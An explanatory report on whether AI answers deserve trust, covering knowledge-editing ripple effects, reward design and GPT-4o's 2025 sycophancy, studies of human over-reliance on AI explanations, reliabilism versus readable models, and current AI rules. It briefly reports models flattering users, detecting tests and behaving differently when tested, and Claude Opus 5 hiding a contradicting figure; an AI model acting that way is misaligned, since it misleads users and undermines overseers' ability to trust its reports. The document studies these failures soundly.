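Knowledge editing changes a model's weights to replace a particular fact. The editor supplies the new answer, and a program calculates a change to the weights that makes this answer more likely and is meant to leave other knowledge unchanged. The correction then doesn't have to be included in the prompt.

One fact usually implies others, so changing only the direct answer isn't enough. Suppose an editor updates a model after an imaginary company moves its headquarters from Lyon to Oslo:

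| Question | Before | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| In which city is the company based? | Lyon | Oslo |
| In which country is it based? | France | Norway |
| What is that country's currency? | euro | krone |
| Who founded the company? | Marie Dubois | Marie Dubois |
| What is the currency of France? | euro | euro |

A ripple test checks whether the second and third answers change along with the first. If the model now places the company in Oslo but still answers "France" to the second question, the correction has changed the first answer but made the model inconsistent. The last two questions check whether the correction caused any damage.

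*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a set of such tests, RippleEdits, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to update the facts that followed from an edit. This is likely because the model stores the company's country as a separate fact instead of inferring it from the city. It may have learned both from the same articles, so changing one leaves the other in place.

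*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines how ripple effects relate to the similarity between facts' gradients. A gradient is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make an answer more likely. If making "Oslo" more likely requires similar changes to making "Norway" more likely, an edit that promotes one should also promote the other. But logically unrelated facts can also be correlated inside a model, and *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted side effects to such correlations.

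Researchers are still trying to control these effects, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). The 2023 result shows one way that edits fail, but it doesn't measure how often the best current methods fail. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues left TeachMe's model fixed and stored corrections outside it, citing the risk of uncontrolled changes to other answers.

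### In the next round of training

Developers can also learn from many users' corrections and ratings at once. A thumbs-down is much less informative than a correction because it doesn't show what was wrong or what the answer should have been. To use such ratings in reinforcement learning, developers commonly train a second model to predict how users would rate a response. The predicted rating is usually one part of the reward, alongside measures of accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

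The balance between these parts can decide whether training favours the truth or agreement. Suppose some users wrongly believe that the dose is 660 mg. If 30% of them would approve of the correct answer and 80% would approve of an answer that agrees with them, a reward split equally between accuracy and approval gives:

- Correct answer: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65
- Agreeable answer: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

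If accuracy makes up a fifth of the reward, the correct answer scores 0.44 and the agreeable one scores 0.64. In this example, training favours agreement whenever accuracy makes up less than a third of the reward.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

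The new model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. It finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

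This was OpenAI's early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The trial was also poorly suited to finding the problem, because it too measured users' approval. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

### Testing whether a correction lasts

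A full test would follow one correction through new sessions and compare the corrected system with an identical copy that never received the correction. Suppose a user tells an assistant that one clinic records weights in pounds. The tester would then measure four things:

- Retention: does the assistant still convert that clinic's weights after a week, and after many unrelated tasks?
- Spread: does it also convert them when it calculates a different drug's dose or a child's body mass index?
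- Damage: does it leave weights from clinics that use kilograms alone, and answer unrelated questions as well as before?
- Reversal: if the clinic switches to kilograms, or the user was mistaken, does the assistant stop converting in all the cases where it had started?

The uncorrected copy is necessary because the assistant might have got some answers right without the correction. If the corrected copy gets 80 of 100 related questions right and the uncorrected copy gets 60, the correction has added 20 points. If the correction is then successfully reversed, the two copies should perform about equally well again.

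Existing studies cover parts of this test. TeachMe's experiments measured how far corrections spread and some of the damage they caused, and Mao and colleagues tried to undo saved claims. Reversal deserves more attention because a wrong correction does more harm when it is hard to remove. A user can delete a note, but Mao and colleagues' results suggest that the user should also check later answers. To undo its GPT-4o update, OpenAI had to withdraw the whole version, including any changes that had worked.

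## Do explanations and visible inconsistencies help people judge an AI's answers?

People rely on an AI appropriately if they follow its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that they accept, and under-reliance is the share of its right answers that they reject. An explanation can lower one of these rates while raising the other. Suppose a nurse reviews 100 doses that an AI has suggested, half of them wrong, with and without explanations:

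| | Right doses accepted | Wrong doses accepted | Total accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 60 | 60 |
| With explanations | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70 | 60 |

With explanations, the nurse agrees with the AI more often but is no better at telling right doses from wrong ones. Under-reliance falls from 30% to 20%, and over-reliance rises from 50% to 60%.

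If 80 of the 100 doses had been right, the same change would have raised her correct judgements from 66 to 72. An explanation can therefore seem to improve people's judgement when it only makes them agree more with an AI that is usually right.

### People and AI as a team

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in earlier research. In one study they cite, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

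Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. Several groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument written by an expert for the logic questions.

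On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its recommendation. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

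Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people judged them about 5% more accurately if they saw explanations. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's errors and learned to trust it less.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links to sources separately. In their experiment, 308 people each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from an invented assistant, Theta, that was right half the time. The researchers generated Theta's explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't. The last column below averages participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

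| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed more with Theta's wrong answers than with its right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. They raised it more for right answers, but Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two increases.

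When the AI's answers came with sources, people agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where Theta provided sources. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, and they still answered incorrectly most of the time. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users can't take for granted.

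### When an explanation contradicts itself

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations didn't.

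The contradictions probably helped, but the researchers didn't plant them or compare consistent and inconsistent explanations of the same answer, so the three questions may just have been easier. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also lead people to reject a right answer.

Participants accepted the wrong answer about seven times in ten even when they were shown a contradiction. A reader has to compare two numbers with the claim above them to notice the contradiction about Brazil. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such conflicts.

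People also notice when a model gives different answers to the same question. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and one said they trusted it less because it answered simple questions inconsistently.

Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations described, at least partly faithfully, how it had reached its answers. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this.

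### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. In its experiments, 301 people each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Their score was how often they gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one (guessing would score 0.5).

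People scored between 0.59 and 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the AI's answers. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

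The wording of that phrase could help people judge an answer. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the expressed confidence happened to match the model's probability, and people distinguished right from wrong answers better in those cases. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, their accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because people can suspect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

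### When checking is cheaper than solving

These results suggest that explanations mainly persuade. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people instead weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem.

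Suppose 20% of an AI's answers are wrong, each uncorrected mistake costs $5, and checking catches and corrects 90% of mistakes. Checking an answer then saves 0.2 × 0.9 × $5 = 90 cents on average, so it makes sense only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than that.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. In some conditions, the AI also highlighted its path through the maze. When its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

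Highlighting clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. The estimated reduction was 1.74 in the units of the statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. In the easy mazes, the estimate was 0.16, and its interval included zero. People could solve an easy maze almost as quickly as they could check the path.

The form of the explanation mattered too. Written directions such as "left, up, right" helped no more than giving no explanation, presumably because tracing them through the maze takes so much work. They didn't increase over-reliance either, so the mere presence of an explanation doesn't always persuade people. In a follow-up with 15 participants, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

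This account explains many of the other results. Reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much work as thinking the question through, so an explanation saves little effort. Most participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues lacked the knowledge to check the explanations, so they had to rely on cues such as length and tone. Sources made checking easier for Theta's users, though most didn't open them.

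But every wrong maze answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules, like a faithful but invalid explanation. A language model's explanations often lack this advantage, because the model can support a wrong answer with an argument that contains no obvious error.

Readers who check only the stated steps may also overlook a missing one. If a model reads 44 lb as 44 kg and writes "44 × 15 = 660", the multiplication is right, so the reader can find the mistake only by returning to the question and noticing the unit, which is most of the work of solving it. By contrast, finding the factors of 8,633 by hand can take two dozen divisions, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Explanations are most useful for problems like the second, whose answers are hard to find but easy to confirm.

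### Reading a reasoning model's steps

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people benefit from reading a reasoning model's chain of thought. They showed high-school graduates answers by DeepSeek-R1 to difficult Indian engineering entrance questions. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and saw one type of explanation, with 25 people per type:

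| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought make people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Their figures don't support this, because people who read the chain of thought accepted more right answers but about the same share of wrong ones. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better.

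The researchers favour giving arguments for and against, which produced the lowest over-reliance. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the drop in over-reliance from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance. Overall, participants were right 60.4% of the time with either the two-sided arguments or the full chain.

The chain of thought helped only when people didn't already know the solution, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict. Among participants who said they didn't know how to solve the problem, accuracy was 58.9% with the chain and 46.7% with only the answer. Among those who thought they might solve it given time, the figures were 61.7% and 47.4%. Among those who said they knew the solution, accuracy was lower with the chain (63.6%) than without it (80.0%), although this group was small.

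The results also suggested that explanations persuaded participants. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but judged it correctly only 55.8%of the time. They rated the one-sided arguments highest for showing how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments after the AI had answered.

### Finding a wrong step

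Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used GPT-5 to generate solutions in six formats and planted one wrong step in some of them. They then asked 50 people recruited through university classes to identify the wrong step or report that there was no error.

| Format | Preferred overall | Wrong step found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
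| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, was among the worst for finding errors. A developer who chose a format based on users' preferences could therefore make mistakes harder to spot.

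The exact ranking is less certain. Each person judged one solution per format in this part of the study, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably a difference of about two false alarms versus five. Also, in one set of factual questions, some formats had planted errors while others had none.

The study made mistakes unusually easy to find. Participants knew they were looking for an error, and the solutions averaged fewer than four steps, whereas a reasoning model may write pages. The planted errors were wrong calculations and false premises, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a missing conversion from pounds.

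### Checking and correcting in ordinary use

Outside an experiment, people choose whether to read a model's reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users of reasoning models said they reviewed the reasoning sometimes or often. The researchers chose participants for their experience with these models, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users.

Inviting people to correct an AI helps only if they know something it doesn't. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants could judge reviews themselves, and together with the AI they did better than either alone. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Participants in these controlled experiments could judge or replace an answer but couldn't point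 out an error to the model and see whether its answer improved.

The over-reliance rates from these experiments don't carry over directly to everyday use. Most participants were paid for short tasks with little at stake, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Researchers also made wrong answers common to study how people responded to them. If only 2% of answers were wrong, instead of 20%, the check in the earlier example would save 9 cents instead of 90, and people could reasonably check less often. They might then accept 90% of wrong answers instead of 50%, but the mistakes they accepted would still fall from 10 to about 2 per 100 answers.

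The cost of a mistake matters just as much. If a wrong dose caused $5,000 of harm, checking would save $90 on average even with an AI that was wrong only 2% of the time. A nurse would then have good reason to check every dose, even if previous doses had rarely been wrong.

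## Should trust rest on these criteria or on a record of correct answers?

A nurse might trust an AI system because its past doses were right, without understanding how it calculates them. Medicine often relies on track records in this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. If a good record is enough to justify using a drug, it may also be enough to justify trusting an AI system.

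### The case for a tested record

Philosophers call this view reliabilism. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies the idea to computer simulations, which involve more steps than anyone could check. Durán later extended it to algorithms in general.

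Durán and Formanek want more than a count of correct results. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation: the program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements of the real world.
- Robustness: models with different structures give the same result.
- History: earlier uses succeeded or failed.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

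They also expect users to have reasons for trusting each source, which Goldman's version doesn't require. A hospital couldn't vouch for a dosing system by citing a validation test unless it had reason to think the test worked.

A reliabilist can accept consistency and correction as criteria. Checking whether different models agree is similar to testing consistency, and a system that accepts valid corrections will build a better record. The disagreement is over faithful explanation, which a reliabilist doesn't require.

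Medicine also shows how a convincing explanation can mislead. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. The theory made a proper test seem unnecessary, and surgeons went without one until clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

Rejecting an accurate system because it is opaque can also lead to deaths. The Prindle Institute's *The Insufficiency of Black Box AI* describes a system by Google and Imperial College London that read mammograms better than one doctor and about as well as two, but with no readily available explanation of the patterns it used. Suppose such a system finds 90 of every 100 cancers, and a system that people can understand finds 80. A hospital that chooses the second for its explanations will miss ten more of every 100 cancers.

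### Where a record runs out

A system's record is evidence only about conditions like those that produced it. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a simpler model trained on the same data had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The rule's predictions were correct for patients who got that care, but a hospital that used them to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma.

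Reliabilists can reply that the record was for a different task, and that regulators could approve AI systems for particular uses, as they approve drugs for particular conditions. That is sensible, but the researchers found the problem by reading the simpler model's rules, and could not have detected it from the network's accuracy on past patients. Restricting use is also harder with a language model, which people use for thousands of tasks that nobody has tested separately.

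A record of correct answers can miss rare failures even when conditions stay the same. Suppose a system has calculated 1,000 doses without a dangerous error. If its true error rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of achieving that record (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The record therefore supports 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.3%, or 3,000 dangerous doses in a million. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a dangerous error.

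The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single grave error can be reason enough to stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software included parts from the Ariane 4, where they had worked properly. The new rocket's path changed faster, and the software tried to store a number too large for the space available.

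Durán's defence separates random errors from systematic ones. If a grave error recurs when someone runs the system again under similar conditions, it is almost certainly systematic. If the error is random, he calls it bad luck and sees no need to stop trusting the system. But suppose a language model recommends a fatal dose in one of every 10,000 runs. A second run would almost certainly give the right dose, so the error would look like bad luck, even though every run carries the same risk.

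When an error is systematic, Durán checks whether the evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. A face-recognition system with an excellent record may fail when people start wearing masks, so its users should specify the conditions under which it is reliable. In another case, software wrongly flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had checked whether it could distinguish her prescriptions from her pets'. These are good diagnoses, but they came after the failure, and somebody had to find out what the software had relied on.

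A record is least informative when a system behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only then. An AI model may also detect a test, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning sometimes showed that it had. Records from ordinary use help, but they can't show what a model would do with an opportunity it hasn't had yet. The model's reasoning might give a warning, even if it isn't a complete or faithful explanation.

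### The case for models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should use models that people can understand directly, instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.

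Even an explanation that predicts every output can be unfaithful. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica modelled COMPAS's scores with a simple model that included race, and accused the program of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race directly. Rudin objects to the inference about how COMPAS works and doesn't claim that its scores are fair.

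She also disputes the belief that readable models are less accurate. A model with three if-then rules, based on age and criminal history, predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Understandable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, which improved accuracy much more.

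Readable models also make errors in use easier to catch. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge may not realise this, whereas anyone could see such an omission in a model made of three written rules.

Rudin's argument is strongest for data that fit in a table, with columns such as age and blood pressure. She accepts that some high-stakes decisions might need an opaque model, but had not come across such a decision in her own work. Language models are harder to replace, because no readable model can answer such a wide range of questions. Their chains of thought often omit what influenced the answer, so they are not a reliable account of how the model reached it.

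But many decisions that people might give to a language model don't need one. The dose calculation, for example, is a one-line formula. A language model could extract the weight and its unit from a doctor's note and show both to the nurse, and the formula could then be used to calculate the dose. The extraction would be the only opaque step, and the nurse could check it at a glance.

Some failures blamed on opacity are failures of testing. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that Google replaced the US government's air quality index with a private company's opaque model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin cites pollution models that rated dangerously polluted air as safe. Anyone could have exposed such an error by comparing the model's output with air sensor readings, without knowing how the model worked.

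When the opaque model is more accurate, the better choice depends on what people do with each model's output. Suppose the opaque model finds 90 cancers and doctors follow up 70% of them, while the readable model finds 80 and doctors follow up 90%. The opaque model would lead to treatment for 63 patients and the readable one for 72. This outcome is possible, but it needs to be tested in a trial, because explanations can also make people accept more wrong answers.

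### Reasons that people can contest

A good record may justify a bank in using a system, but it doesn't give a rejected customer any way to challenge the decision. Even when the system is right about 98% of loan applicants, an applicant can't tell whether she is one of the 2%. If the bank explains that it rejected her for missing three payments, she can correct the mistake by showing that they were someone else's. The woman with the pets could likewise have cleared up her case quickly if she had known which prescriptions counted against her.

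The stated reason is useful only if it is faithful. If the system really rejected the applicant because of her postcode, disproving the missed payments won't get her the loan. One solution is for a loan officer to decide the case again under published criteria. The bank then has to explain the officer's decision to her, and how the model reached its own matters less. This works only if the officer is free to overrule the model and has time to do so.

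In *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, Bjerring and Busch (2020) accept that doctors would be obliged to follow AI systems more accurate than themselves, but argue that opaque systems conflict with the ideal of doctors and patients deciding together. A patient may want fewer side effects even at a higher risk of death. A doctor who knows only that the system recommends surgery can't tell whether it gave any weight to side effects.

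Few patients could verify a system's record themselves either, so most people who trust a record have to trust whoever collected it. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that those responsible for a system cannot simply assume its results are correct, because errors can have serious moral and legal consequences.

### Do people meet the same standard?

It may seem unfair to require machines to explain their decisions faithfully if people can't do so themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one study, they asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked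 about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

Another study closely resembles a hint test. People who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across several sets of words, such cues doubled the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. People explained their choice by saying, for instance, that their mother used Tide. About half of those who gave a target answer would have given it anyway, so many of these explanations may have been true. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, which means that their explanations can be plausible without being faithful.

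*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion, calling their review selective and arguing that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson also noted that observers often gave the same explanations as participants. The 1981 paper objects that this doesn't show participants lacked access to their own reasons, because both groups could have been right.

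Choice-blindness experiments avoid some of these problems. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed the swap immediately in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when the researchers counted everyone who later claimed to have noticed.

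Many of the others explained a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wore none, so the earrings can't have been his reason. In 2010, the researchers repeated the trick in a supermarket with jams and teas, using jars with a compartment at each end. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, then sampled their supposed favourite again and explained why they preferred it. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

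These were quick choices with little at stake, so doctors and judges may explain their considered decisions better. But the experiments show that sincere, fluent explanations can be false, and that people's explanations aren't perfectly faithful.

The usual reply is that society holds people to account in other ways. A doctor can lose her licence, and a lawyer can question her under oath about what she knew. An AI system has no career to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the company that built it or the hospital that used it. Its mistakes can also spread further than one doctor's, because a flaw in a widely used model can affect patients in thousands of hospitals at once.

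Accountability doesn't make people's explanations faithful. A judge's written opinion may leave out what swayed her, but an appeal court can test the reasons she gives, and lawyers can hold her to them in the next case. A model's explanation doesn't commit it to anything in its next conversation. Because institutions do less to enforce consistency in AI systems, consistency is a more important criterion for them than for people.

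AI systems are in one respect easier to hold to account than people, because a tester can make a model decide the same case 1,000 times with only the defendant's name changed, which nobody can do with a judge. The fact that people make mistakes too is therefore a poor excuse for accepting unexplained AI decisions without such tests.

### What current rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets its main requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can override or stop the system and know the danger of relying on it too much. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and inconsistencies, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. A system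 could meet the requirement for consistent performance by being equally accurate every month, even if its answers contradicted one another.

Article 86 covers most kinds of listed high-risk system. When a decision based on such a system significantly affects someone, that person has a right to have the organisation that made the decision explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right is closer to the right to reasons than to faithfulness, since it doesn't clearly require an account of how the model reached its output.

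An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect until the postponed rules apply.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats being valid and reliable as a necessary condition for trustworthiness, which partly supports the reliabilists. It also lists explainability and interpretability as characteristics of trustworthy AI, and calls accurate but opaque systems undesirable. It says that accuracy and interpretability can conflict, and leaves organisations to choose between them based on context.

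NIST is revising the framework. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commerce Department was preparing changes to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, and that banking and software groups asked it to keep the core structure. NIST has also drafted a method for organisations to design their own AI tests, with public comments due by 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

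Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, a model's reasoning can be exploratory but should lead into the final answer and reflect the model's real reasons. Claude Opus 5 didn't meet this standard of faithfulness when it hid a figure that contradicted its answer about working capital. Under the constitution, Claude should also behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Much of the guidance on correction is about letting people adjust, retrain or shut down the model, which is different from changing an answer when given good evidence.

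The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and that a model shouldn't change its position just to agree with the user. They also say models should be honest about what they did and what information they used, but OpenAI shows users at most a summary of the chain of thought.

| | Consistency | Faithful explanation | Correction |
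|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Steady performance and resilience to inconsistencies | Partly: the system's role and the main elements of a decision | People can override or stop the system |
| NIST framework | Reliability and robustness | Explainability and interpretability | People may need to step in when a system can't correct its errors |
| Anthropic's constitution | Same behaviour whether or not it is being tested | Reasoning should reflect the real reasons | People can adjust, retrain or shut down the model |
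| OpenAI's Model Spec | Same facts however the user phrases the question | Honesty about actions and information used | No change of position just to agree |

The Act will be legally binding on high-risk systems, while NIST's framework is voluntary and the company documents mainly describe intended behaviour. None of the four sets a minimum score for logical consistency, faithfulness or the ability to tell good corrections from bad ones.
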